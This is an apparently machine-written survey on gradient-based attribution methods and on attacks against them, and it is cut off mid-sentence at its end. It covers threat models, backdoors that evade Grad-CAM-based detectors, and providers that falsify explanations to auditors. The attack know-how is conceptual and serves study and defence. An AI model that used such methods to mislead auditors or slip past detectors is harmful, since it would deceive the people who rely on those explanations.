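# Robust gradient-based attribution in deep networks: threat models, attacks and defences

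## How gradient-based attribution works, and what an adversarial example is

Gradient-based attribution methods explain individual predictions of deep neural networks. They differentiate a network's output with respect to its input or one of its inner layers, and turn the derivatives into a score for each input feature. In an image the features are usually pixels, and in a text they are words or pieces of words. A high score means that the feature contributed a lot to the prediction. People use the scores to debug models and to check whether a model relies on sensible evidence. For instance, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) applied one such method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and found the scores concentrated on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions. Researchers study robust attribution because attackers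 can manipulate these scores.

### Logits, probabilities and the input gradient

An image classifier takes an image x, in effect a long list of numbers, and produces one number for each class it can name. These raw numbers are the logits, or class scores, and S_c(x) stands for the logit of class c. The class with the largest logit is the prediction. Most classifiers also pass the logits through the softmax function, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

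P_c(x) = exp(S_c(x)) / Σ_k exp(S_k(x))

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The input gradient, ∂S_c/∂x, is the list of partial derivatives of one logit with respect to each input feature. The entry for pixel i is the rate at which the logit changes as pixel i gets brighter while the other pixels stay fixed. Deep-learning software computes the whole list in a single backward pass, which starts at the output and applies the chain rule layer by layer. This takes an amount of computation comparable to making the prediction, however many pixels there are.

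One can differentiate the probability instead of the logit, but the result is different. The quotient rule gives

∂P_c/∂x = P_c × (∂S_c/∂x − Σ_k P_k ∂S_k/∂x)

so the gradient of a probability mixes in the gradients of all the other classes, and it shrinks towards zero once the network is nearly certain. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ran into the mixing when they synthesised images to represent a class. An optimiser can raise the probability of "dog" by pushing down every other class, without making the image any more dog-like, so they maximised the logit. Usage still varies. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial on gradient-based attribution, allow either quantity.

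An attribution is a vector with one score for each input feature. For an image, the scores can be arranged in the image's grid and viewed as a heatmap, called an attribution map. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual colouring, in which red marks features that raise the chosen output and blue marks features that lower it. Other maps show only magnitudes. Such display choices affect the impression a map makes more than one might expect. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) notes that a few pixels tend to have far larger gradients than the rest, and that the map can be almost entirely black unless one caps these outliers, for example at the 99th percentile.

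### The plain gradient, and the gradient times the input

Simonyan and Vedaldi's reasoning starts from a linear model, S_c(x) = w·x + b, where the size of the weight w_i is a natural measure of how much pixel i matters. A deep network is far from linear. Close to one particular image x₀, though, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function, and the weights of that function are the entries of the input gradient at x₀. Their saliency map is the absolute value of this gradient:

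A_i = |∂S_c/∂x_i|, evaluated at x₀

For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest of the three values at each pixel. The resulting saliency map is meant to rank pixels by their influence on the score, and computing it takes one forward and one backward pass. To test the maps, they used them to draw boxes around objects, with a network trained only on image labels. This gave a top-5 error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, which used more than image labels. The gradient therefore contains information about where the object is, though the map usually looks speckled.

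Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature:

A_i = x_i × ∂S_c/∂x_i

Gradient times input was first used to sharpen attribution maps. Ancona and colleagues argue that a better justification is that it describes the effect of a feature relative to its absence. Their example is a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05 x₁ + 10 x₂. The gradient, (1.05, 10), shows where to put the next euro. If the person put 100,000 into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, gradient times input gives 105,000 and 10,000, the amounts that each investment contributes to the predicted capital. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and gradient times input a global one.

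Multiplying by the input gives any feature with the value 0 a score of 0. If black is 0, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network recognises the ball correctly. Smilkov and colleagues point this out and add that a sharp edge in the image can produce a sharp edge in the map even where the gradient has none.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

Both methods look at the slope of the network at one point, and the slope can mislead. Sundararajan and Taly's example is a network with one input and one ReLU, the common nonlinearity ReLU(z) = max(0, z):

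f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function f(x) equals x for x below 1 and stays at 1 from x = 1 upwards. We can compare the input x = 2 with a baseline, an input that represents the absence of any signal, here x′ = 0. The output rises from f(0) = 0 to f(2) = 1, and the only feature must be responsible for the whole change. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient is 0 and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. The feature has already had its full effect, so a small change in it makes no difference to the output, which researchers call saturation.

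Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance travelled in each feature:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S_c(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, the line runs through the points 2α. The slope is 1 on the first half of the line, where 2α is below 1, and 0 on the second half. The integral is therefore 1/2, and the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is the full change in the output.

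In practice, one approximates the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points, computing one gradient at each. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. In the example, 20 points give 0.9 and 300 give 0.993 if the slope at the kink is set to 0, as is customary. A single point at the input gives 0 again, because with a zero baseline the sum is then gradient times input.

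The attributions depend on the choice of baseline. The usual choice is a black image for images and a vector of zeros for text, but other choices are defensible. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, gives the example f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns 1/2 to each feature. With the baseline (1, 0), it assigns 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second, because only the second differs between the baseline and the input. Both results are correct, since each compares the input with a different baseline.

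### Sensitivity, completeness and implementation invariance

Nobody has true scores to compare an attribution with. Wang, Zhang and colleagues observe in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) that there is one prediction but as many unknown scores as features, so infinitely many attributions would fit. One way to narrow the choice is to set axioms, which are properties that any reasonable attribution should have. Three axioms matter most here.

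*Sensitivity* has two parts. Part (a) requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the network's outputs for them differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. Part (b) requires that a feature gets a score of zero if the network's output does not depend on it. The plain gradient breaks part (a), as the saturation example shows, but satisfies part (b), because the derivative with respect to an irrelevant feature is zero everywhere.

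*Completeness* requires that the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

Σ_i A_i = S_c(x) − S_c(x′)

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness because of the fundamental theorem of calculus. Integrating the derivative of the output along the line gives the total change in output, and the chain rule splits that derivative into one term per feature. Completeness implies part (a) of sensitivity, because if only one feature has changed, the whole difference in output must be attributed to it. Users can also use completeness to check the approximation, since a sum of attributions far from the difference in output means that m was too small.

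*Implementation invariance* requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, even if they are implemented differently. Gradients have this property because a derivative depends only on the function, and integrated gradients has it as a result. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, has it too.

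DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), shows how a sensible method can lack it. DeepLIFT runs the network on the input and on a reference input, and at each nonlinearity it replaces the derivative with a ratio, the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. This takes only one backward pass and it copes with saturation. In the example, the argument of the ReLU goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 1/2, and the final score is 1, as with integrated gradients. Ratios of this kind do not obey the chain rule in general, however. Sundararajan and colleagues compared two networks:

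f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), both output 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives the scores 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, while DeepLIFT's basic rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g.

Published overviews sometimes misstate these properties. A table in Nielsen and Dera's tutorial lists saliency as satisfying sensitivity and integrated gradients as failing on saturation. The one-ReLU example contradicts both entries. At x = 2, saliency gives 0 to the only feature that changed, and the original integrated gradients paper uses this same counterexample to prove that gradients violate sensitivity. The saliency entry would be correct if sensitivity meant only part (b), but the tutorial's definition also includes part (a) and completeness. The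 tutorial explains saturation with the same function, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), and suggests a baseline as a possible remedy. Integrated gradients uses a baseline and returns 1 for this example, so it does not fail on saturation here.

If "No" in that column means that a method does not suffer from saturation, the entry for integrated gradients is right, but the same entry for saliency is wrong. No reading of the marks can fit both methods, because the table marks them identically in both columns even though one returns 0 and the other returns 1. In the more recent survey, Sarpong and Commey agree with the original paper and include a table where saliency fails part (a) and integrated gradients passes both parts. Elsewhere, however, the survey mistakenly cites raw saliency as a method that satisfies part (a).

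### SmoothGrad, relevance propagation and Grad-CAM

The speckle in saliency maps is a separate problem from saturation. It might be a faithful picture of a network that really does depend on scattered pixels. Smilkov and Thorat suspected something more trivial, namely that the derivative fluctuates sharply over tiny distances. They moved an image a very short way in a random direction, so short that the first and last versions looked the same to a person and the network classified every step correctly, and plotted the derivative for one pixel. It swung widely. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, is to add random noise to the image, compute the saliency map, repeat, and average:

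A(x) = (1/n) Σ_k M(x + ν_k)

Here M is the saliency map (or any other gradient-based map) and each ν_k is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They found that σ between 10% and 20% of the range of pixel values worked well on an Inception v3 network, and that using more than about 50 samples made little visible difference. On a random sample of 200 images, the averaged maps looked consistently more coherent than those from the plain gradient or from integrated gradients, though this was judged by eye because there was no ground truth. The averaging was meant to produce cleaner pictures, and researchers only later used it as a defence. It does little to fix saturation. At x = 2 in the one-ReLU example, the average slope equals the probability that the noise moves the input below 1, which is about 0.023 for σ = 0.5.

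Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, splits the output score itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with a quantity called relevance, which at the output equals the network's score, and hand it back from layer to layer, so that ideally the total stays the same all the way to the pixels. They give several rules for the handing back. In the best known, the epsilon rule, a unit i receives from each unit j in the next layer a share proportional to what i fed into j:

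R_i = Σ_j z_ij / (z_j + s × sign(z_j)) × R_j

where z_ij = x_i w_ij is the input that i sends to j, z_j is the total input of j including its bias (a constant that the network adds), and s is a small positive number that prevents division by something close to zero. The bias and s both absorb some relevance, so the total is not exactly conserved.

In the saturation example at x = 2, the hidden unit ReLU(1 − x) outputs 0 and the network's output of 1 comes entirely from the constant bias, so the bias receives all the relevance and x receives none. This is an instance of a general result proved by Ancona and colleagues, that the epsilon rule is equivalent to gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. Sundararajan and colleagues had grouped LRP with DeepLIFT as methods that use a baseline to solve the sensitivity problem, which is mistaken for the epsilon rule in these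 networks. The equivalence also means that the criticism that LRP depends on the implementation does not apply to the epsilon rule in ReLU networks, so claims about LRP need to specify the rule.

Guided backpropagation also changes the backward pass. At each ReLU, it discards the signal if the unit was inactive or the signal is negative. The resulting images are crisp, but Shrikumar and colleagues point out that they can omit inputs that count against a class.

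Grad-CAM stops before it reaches the pixels. It works on convolutional networks, whose inner layers consist of feature maps, small grids that each record where in the image some pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last convolutional layer, with maps A^k, and give each map a weight equal to the average gradient of the logit over the map's Z positions:

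α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

The ReLU keeps only the regions that raise the class score, since negative ones probably belong to other classes. The resulting map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the VGG network, and has to be enlarged to cover the image. But it clearly depends on the class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map for either animal, while Grad-CAM highlights the animal named by the class. On VGG-16, bounding boxes from Grad-CAM missed the object for the top prediction in 56.5% of images, compared with 61.1% for boxes from the plain gradient.

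| Method | Purpose | Cost of one map | Score at x = 2 in the saturation example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (saliency) | Rank features by local influence | One forward and one backward pass | 0 |
| Gradient times input | Estimate each feature's contribution | One forward and one backward pass | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Split the change from a baseline among the features | Usually 20 to 300 gradient computations | 1 |
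| SmoothGrad | Remove visual noise | One gradient computation per noisy copy, often about 50 | 0.023 (σ = 0.5) |
| LRP, epsilon rule | Hand the output score back to the features | One forward and one backward pass | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | Locate the region that supports a class | One forward and a partial backward pass | Does not apply (no feature maps) |

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

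The derivatives used to explain a prediction can also help an attacker change it. Simonyan and colleagues described the saliency map as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most, which is the same information an attacker wants.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that the network's prediction changes. Suppose the network correctly assigns an input x to class y, and let δ be a perturbation, the list of changes to the individual features. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if δ is no larger than a limit ε and the network assigns x + δ to a class other than y. A network has prediction robustness at x, up to size ε, if no such δ exists.

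The size of a perturbation is usually measured by one of two norms. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single feature. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Shifting every number by 8/255, a barely visible amount, gives a perturbation with an L-infinity norm of 0.03 and an L2 norm of about 12. Turning one black pixel white gives an L-infinity norm of 1 but an L2 norm of only 1.7. Both norms are convenient stand-ins for what a person would notice, and robustness under one does not necessarily carry over to the other at the same value of ε.

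A linear score w·x gives the simplest example of why such small changes matter. Under an L-infinity limit, the most damaging perturbation moves every feature by ε in the direction that lowers the score, and the score drops by ε × Σ_i |w_i|. If the weights in the earlier image model have an average absolute value of only 0.001, this perturbation with ε = 8/255 still lowers the score by 4.7, because more than 150,000 tiny effects add up. For a deep network, the input gradient takes the place of w as long as the perturbation is small enough for the linear approximation to hold.

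The usual defence is adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for the network weights θ that make the average loss L, a measure of error, as small as possible on the training data D. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst permitted perturbation of each example. Nielsen and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E_(x,y)~D { max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) }

where Δ is the set of permitted perturbations, for example all δ with an L-infinity norm of at most ε, and E stands for the average over the data.

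For a linear classifier with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, the inner problem has an exact solution. The worst-case perturbation lowers y(w·x + b), which is positive when the classification is correct, by ε × Σ_i |w_i|. Adversarial training is then ordinary training with this penalty subtracted from y(w·x + b) for every example, and it tends to remove weight from features whose typical contribution is smaller than ε.

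Deep networks have no such formula for the inner maximum, so it has to be found by search. The common choice is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step that increases the loss and, if the result lies outside Δ, moves it back in. Each step needs another forward and backward pass, so a ten-step search makes each weight update take roughly eleven times as much computation. The search may also miss the true maximum, and the network then trains on perturbations weaker than the worst ones. Nielsen and colleagues therefore describe adversarial training as a limited defence against known attacks, one that increases the size of perturbation an attacker needs.

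## Who can attack an explanation, and what they want

An attacker who builds an adversarial example wants to change the model's prediction. Other attackers target the attribution that comes with the prediction, because people rely on it. An auditor may use it to check a lender for discrimination, and a doctor may use it to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. Calling an attribution method robust means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker can change, what they know, what limits they keep to and what they want to achieve.

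*SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) gives the fullest scheme, and Noppel's doctoral thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (2026), extends it. Both works use the term "explanations", which includes attributions, and the attacks are named accordingly.

### What the attacker can change

Most research assumes an attacker who changes the input. They may submit it themselves, as a loan applicant does, or intercept it on its way to the model. They can also change it without seeing it, as in Noppel's example of an attacker who tampers with sensors before delivery so that the sensors add a pattern to what they record.

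Other attackers influence the model by changing its training data. Zhang and colleagues (2021) surrounded chosen inputs with poisoned training examples, which altered the attributions for those inputs. The method takes a lot of effort for the few inputs it affects.

An attacker with access to the model can change a trained network's weights or replace the network. Companies that train models for customers can do this, and so can anyone who uploads a model for others to download.

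The last kind of attacker controls the whole system that returns predictions and explanations. Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) showed how a dishonest provider could make decisions with a biased model but take the explanation from an unbiased model that gives a similar prediction. A more stable attribution method would not help the recipient, because the explanation describes a model that did not make the decision.

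In 2024, Noppel and Wressnegger counted three attacker capabilities and treated data poisoning as an indirect way to manipulate the model. The thesis counts data poisoning as a fourth capability. One reason to keep it separate is that an attacker can control the system without controlling the data. For example, a lender that runs its own service can overwrite every output, but it cannot alter training data held by the company that built the model.

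### What the attacker knows, and which limits they keep to

A white-box attacker knows the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. Researchers also apply these terms to explanation methods, and call gradient-based attribution white-box because it needs the weights. The two uses are independent, so a black-box attacker can target a white-box explanation method. Tamam and colleagues (2022) did this to gradient-based attributions with a genetic algorithm that tries many candidate changes.

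Input attackers usually keep to a norm ball, which means that the perturbation δ has a norm of at most ε. Some attackers may instead change only a patch, but as much as they like:

x̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ v

Here x̃ is the manipulated input, m is a mask that is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside, v holds the content of the patch, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A patch can be visible, like a sticker on a road sign. A universal perturbation has to work on every input, for example as a single δ that the attacker adds to all of them. It is harder to find than a perturbation for one input, but the attacker only has to find it once.

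Model attackers face other limits, because a customer will probably test the model before using it. The simplest condition is that test accuracy hardly drops:

accuracy(original) − accuracy(manipulated) ≤ ε

The thesis prints this condition with the two accuracies swapped, so that even a useless model would meet it, but the 2024 paper states it correctly. A stricter condition is agreement, the share of inputs for which the two models predict the same class. Two models with 90% accuracy can make their mistakes on entirely different inputs, and so disagree on 20% of all inputs. A comparison with the original model's predictions would reveal this disagreement even if an accuracy test did not. Noppel considers accuracy more sensible in most cases, but finds agreement appropriate when the attacker replaces a model that is already in use.

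### Alter, preserve or ignore

The system outputs a prediction and an explanation, and an attacker can try to alter, preserve or ignore each. Altering the prediction while ignoring the explanation gives an ordinary adversarial example. Preserving both is not an attack. Four of the remaining combinations have names.

A prediction-preserving attack changes the explanation but not the prediction. Suppose a lender approves a loan when f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) is above 0.5, where x₁ rates the applicant's income and x₂ rates the neighbourhood. At (1, 1.01) the gradient is (0, 1), which attributes the approval entirely to the neighbourhood. If the lender lowers x₂ by 0.02 before an audit, the gradient at the new input, (1, 0.99), is (1, 0). The loan is still approved, but the explanation the auditor sees now attributes the decision to income alone. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and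 Vlachos, 2020) describes an insurer with a similar motive, which might use health data illegally and leave the data out of its explanations.

An explanation-preserving attack changes the prediction but keeps the explanation looking normal. For example, an attacker could alter a scan so that the model misses a tumour while the attribution map still looks the way the doctor expects. The attacker has to control the map because an ordinary adversarial example often disturbs it. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) reports that attacks aimed only at the prediction typically shifted the explanation a good deal, which could warn an auditor. Its new attack produced chosen wrong predictions and kept the explanation close to the original. "Dual-target" in the title refers to these two aims, but in Noppel's terms the attack is explanation-preserving.

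A dual attack alters both the prediction and the attribution map. A clinic that earns money from a procedure might make the model report a lesion in a healthy scan and make the map highlight a spot where a lesion would be plausible.

In an explanation-only attack, the attacker does not care what happens to the prediction. A competitor who wants to discredit the lender only needs the reasons sent to applicants to be absurd, whether or not some decisions change. Noppel added this class in the thesis; it is not in the 2024 paper.

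An attacker who alters explanations must also choose what they should look like. Let A(x) be the original attribution, A(x̃) the manipulated one, and d a measure of distance between attributions.

- A targeted attack minimises d(A(x̃), t) for a fixed target t. On every scan, the map might show the same bright square in a corner.
- An untargeted attack maximises d(A(x̃), A(x)). Any map will do if it is far from the original, for instance one in which the k highest-scored pixels have lost their scores.
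- A semitargeted attack minimises d(A(x̃), μ(A(x), x)), where the function μ computes a separate target for each input. The map might lose its highlight on the tumour and otherwise stay as it was.

For a single input, a semitargeted attack is the same as a targeted one. The two differ over many inputs, where a semitargeted attacker has to follow a rule. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) carried out a semitargeted attack by fine-tuning networks to swap the attributions of two classes. They also carried out a targeted attack by making networks produce the same map for every input.

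The table gives published examples for the combinations of capability and objective.

| Attacker changes | Explanation-only | Prediction-preserving | Explanation-preserving | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | – | Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) | Zhang and colleagues (2020) | Subramanya and colleagues (2019) |
| Data | Baniecki and Biecek | Zhang and colleagues (2021) | Noppel (with an input change) | – |
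| Model | – | Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) | Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023) | Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023) |
| System | – | Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) | – | Schneider and colleagues |

Subramanya and colleagues changed the prediction with a patch and suppressed the attribution on the patch itself, which would otherwise have revealed the attack. In Noppel's composite attack, poisoned training data produce the wrong prediction, and a small change to each input then restores a fitting explanation. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger used backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a secret pattern in the input. Schneider and colleagues reported the opposite of the model's prediction together with an attribution for that opposite class, so both outputs differed from the model's real ones.

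An attack may still be possible where a dash appears. For example, an attacker can turn a prediction-preserving attack into an explanation-only attack by dropping the condition on the prediction, which makes the task easier.

### Where a defence can act

Before a model goes into use, developers can check the training data, choose a less vulnerable architecture, train in a way that makes attributions more stable, and inspect and clean the finished model. During operation, they can screen inputs, retest the model on suspicious inputs collected over time, and compare its predictions with its explanations. They can also replace the explanation method, for instance with an average over several methods.

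Researchers have covered these points unevenly. Noppel found no method for cleaning training data that was designed against attacks on explanations, and only one for cleaning models. That method replaces a network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between layers, and nobody knows whether it works against an attacker who expects it. Some defences against wrong predictions also depend on attributions. SentiNet and Februus use Grad-CAM to find backdoor patterns in images, and Noppel's backdoors got past both by making Grad-CAM highlight a different region.

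The right defence also depends on the attacker's objective. Keeping attributions stable under small input changes hinders a prediction-preserving attacker, who wants to change the attribution, but helps an explanation-preserving one, who wants to change the prediction and keep the attribution the same. The attribution would expose the second attacker only if it changed visibly when the predicted class changed.

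If the attacker runs the system, only outsiders can defend against it, and they may see only inputs and outputs. Schneider and colleagues proved that some lies are undetectable under these conditions. For example, someone who does not know what a cat is cannot distinguish an honest provider from one that consistently swaps the labels "cat" and "dog" and gives explanations to match. Outsiders can catch other lies by comparing decisions. If two applications differ only in gender and get different decisions, an explanation that gives gender no weight must be false. However, Merrer and Trédan found that catching a dishonest remote service this way can take an impractical number of queries.

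Schneider and colleagues recommend giving auditors a legal right to access the model. Auditors could then recompute the explanations and compare them with the ones the provider reported. This would expose a provider that explains the wrong model, but not one that has retuned the model's weights, because correctly recomputing the attribution on a manipulated model gives the same misleading result.

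### The ten attack types of Baniecki and Biecek

Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, describe the field with a list of ten common attacks instead of a grid. Each has a short formula. With f for the model and g for the explanation, an adversarial example against an explanation is

x → x′ ⇒ g(f, x) ≠ g(f, x′) and f(x) ≈ f(x′)

which is a prediction-preserving input attack. The list also contains two kinds of data poisoning, three backdoors, the retuning of a model, two kinds of "adversarial model" that hide bias from explanations or from fairness metrics, and trust manipulation, which replaces only the explanation.

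The three backdoors correspond to three of Noppel's objectives. In "fooling" the prediction stays the same, in "red herring" both outputs change, and in "full disguise" only the prediction changes. For input attacks, the list has only the prediction-preserving formula. Baniecki and Biecek cite Zhang and colleagues (2020) and Subramanya and colleagues as examples of this formula, although both attacks change the prediction. The list therefore has no proper place for explanation-preserving and dual input attacks. Its formulas also do not distinguish targeted from untargeted attacks or specify the attacker's knowledge.

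Baniecki and Biecek, in turn, cover attacks that the grid omits. Some target fairness metrics or global explanations, which summarise a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Others change the data used to compute an explanation rather than the data used to train the model. SHAP, for example, estimates each feature's contribution by replacing features with values from reference data, so changing those data changes its scores. Baniecki and Biecek attacked SHAP this way, and the table lists their attack under explanation-only because their formula places no condition on predictions. Integrated gradients has the same weakness because its scores depend on the baseline, which an attacker can change without touching the input or the model. Noppel's data attacks concern only training data, so a dishonest choice of baseline would count as system manipulation.

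Privacy attacks fall outside both schemes because they use the explanation as a tool and do not need to falsify it. Baniecki and Biecek mention one kind but do not count it among the ten. Pachl, Langer and colleagues (2025) include such misuse in their survey, *A View on Vulnerabilites*. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) reviews 25 studies in which attackers used explanations to copy a model, find out whether it was trained on a certain record, or reconstruct private data.

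### How realistic the attackers are

An outsider, such as a loan applicant, is unlikely to have white-box knowledge of the model. Even with full access, the attack takes time. Noppel reports that computing perturbations for ten images against a ResNet classifier and Grad-CAM took about 90 seconds on an ordinary graphics card. That is fast enough to falsify a single scan but too slow to alter a live stream of inputs.

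The norm ball is another simplification. In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (2026), an unconstrained attack left artefacts that listeners could easily hear and lowered a speech quality score to about 2.8 out of a maximum of 4.5. In tables of numbers, a small perturbation may produce an impossible input. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) points out that a phisher can freely choose most features of a page's address. In network traffic records, however, the number of packets limits the number of bytes, so changing each feature separately can produce a record that no real connection would generate.

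Poisoning the training data currently looks like the least practical attack. In a master's thesis that Noppel describes, the attack had to alter every training batch. It worked in some settings, but changing the graphics card model or the order of the batches stopped it.

The most plausible attacker is the model's owner or supplier, who has the weights, doesn't need imperceptible perturbations, and may have a financial or legal reason to mislead. But much of the research is about small input changes, which suit a different attacker.

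### Whether people are deceived

An attack on an explanation achieves little if the reader notices it. Schneider and colleagues recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each of them 25 film reviews. Each review came with a positive or negative label and a Grad-CAM attribution over its words for that label. The label was randomly either the classifier's real prediction or the opposite. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the label was correct.

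Schneider and colleagues excluded people who spent less than five seconds per question or always gave the same answer, which left 140 participants and 3,500 answers. Mean agreement was 3.74 for real predictions and 3.58 for reversed ones. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but small, and on average people leaned towards agreeing even with reversed predictions.

Baniecki and Biecek cite the study as evidence that manipulated explanations deceive many people, but the study reversed the labels and paired them with genuine Grad-CAM attributions for the labels shown. No group saw reversed labels without an attribution, so the study cannot show how much the attributions contributed. It also did not test correct labels with distorted attributions, which is what a prediction-preserving attack produces. The classifier was wrong on 13% of test reviews, so some of the reversed labels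 may have been correct.

A later experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of an explanation. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) asked 50 people to choose a driving route, then showed them recommendations, typically for a longer route, with essentially meaningless explanations. Of the participants, 88% changed their choice at least once. The two most persuasive styles of explanation succeeded more than 43% of the time, compared with 10.7% for an agent that gave a poor recommendation and no explicit explanation. These explanations were text, though, and people may react differently to a heatmap.

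## What it means for an attribution to be robust

Judging a defence against these attacks requires a definition of robustness that specifies how much an attribution may change, and under which changes to the input. Researchers have proposed several different definitions, often under the same name.

### Attributions, predictions and settings

Nielsen and colleagues distinguish attribution robustness from prediction robustness. Attribution robustness concerns how much the attribution map changes when an attacker, or a natural cause such as a shift in the data, slightly perturbs the input.

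A model can have robust predictions without robust attributions, or the reverse. The lender's model f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) approves a loan when its output is above 0.5. At (1, 1.01), reversing the approval takes a perturbation with an L-infinity norm of 0.51, but raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by slightly more than 0.005 each flips the gradient from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The prediction therefore tolerates perturbations about a hundred times as large as the attribution does. A linear score w·x has the same gradient, w, at every input, so its attribution never changes, but a tiny perturbation can change the class of an input close to the threshold.

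Nielsen and colleagues separately list a third kind of instability, in which a map changes with the settings of the method, such as the number of samples in SmoothGrad, while the input and the network stay fixed. The baseline of integrated gradients is another such setting. A map can be very stable under input changes for each baseline and still depend heavily on which baseline the analyst picks.

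### Twelve notions of robustness

Noppel and Wressnegger, in *SoK*, build every notion of attribution robustness from two parts. A restriction selects the pairs of inputs that count, and a requirement (they call it a constraint) says how similar the two attributions must be. A system is robust around x if, for every input x̃,

restriction(x, x̃) ⇒ requirement(x, x̃)

It is robust in general if this holds around every x. Let d be a distance between attributions and F(x) the predicted class. There are two restrictions, which one can also combine or leave out:

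- The inputs are close together: ‖x − x̃‖ ≤ r.
- The inputs have the same predicted class: F(x) = F(x̃).

There are three possible requirements:

- Lipschitz bound: d(A(x), A(x̃)) ≤ K‖x − x̃‖ for a constant K.
- Bounded difference: d(A(x), A(x̃)) ≤ η for a constant η.
- Identical attributions: A(x) = A(x̃).

Noppel and Wressnegger also allow A(x̃) to be multiplied by a positive factor, so only relative scores matter. The formulas above omit this factor, which is safe if all attributions share a scale.

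The four choices of restriction and three requirements combine to give twelve notions of robustness. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, use "attributional robustness" to mean a Lipschitz bound. Ivankay and colleagues (2021 and 2022) and Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2021) use the same term for a bounded difference between the attributions of nearby inputs of the same class, and Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) prove a bound of this type. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) bound the difference between the attributions of nearby inputs regardless of class, but do not name the property.

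Even a single measure can be written with or without a class restriction. Noppel and Wressnegger list the local Lipschitz measure of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) without one, but Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) include one in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*.

| Pairs that count | Lipschitz bound | Bounded difference | Identical attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
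| All | Wang, Wang and colleagues | Too strict | Too strict |
| Same class | – | – | Too strict |
| Close together | Wang, Wang and colleagues; Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | Levine, Singla and Feizi | Some certificates |
| Close together and same class | – | Dombrowski; Ivankay; Sarkar, each with colleagues | – |

The three entries marked "too strict" are Noppel and Wressnegger's judgement. Identical attributions within a class, for instance, would leave one explanation per class.

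Some notions imply others. Adding a restriction weakens a notion, because fewer pairs have to pass. Identical attributions satisfy both a Lipschitz bound and a bounded difference. A Lipschitz bound also implies a bounded difference if the inputs are close together. Suppose the bound holds with constant K for every x̃ within distance r of x. Then

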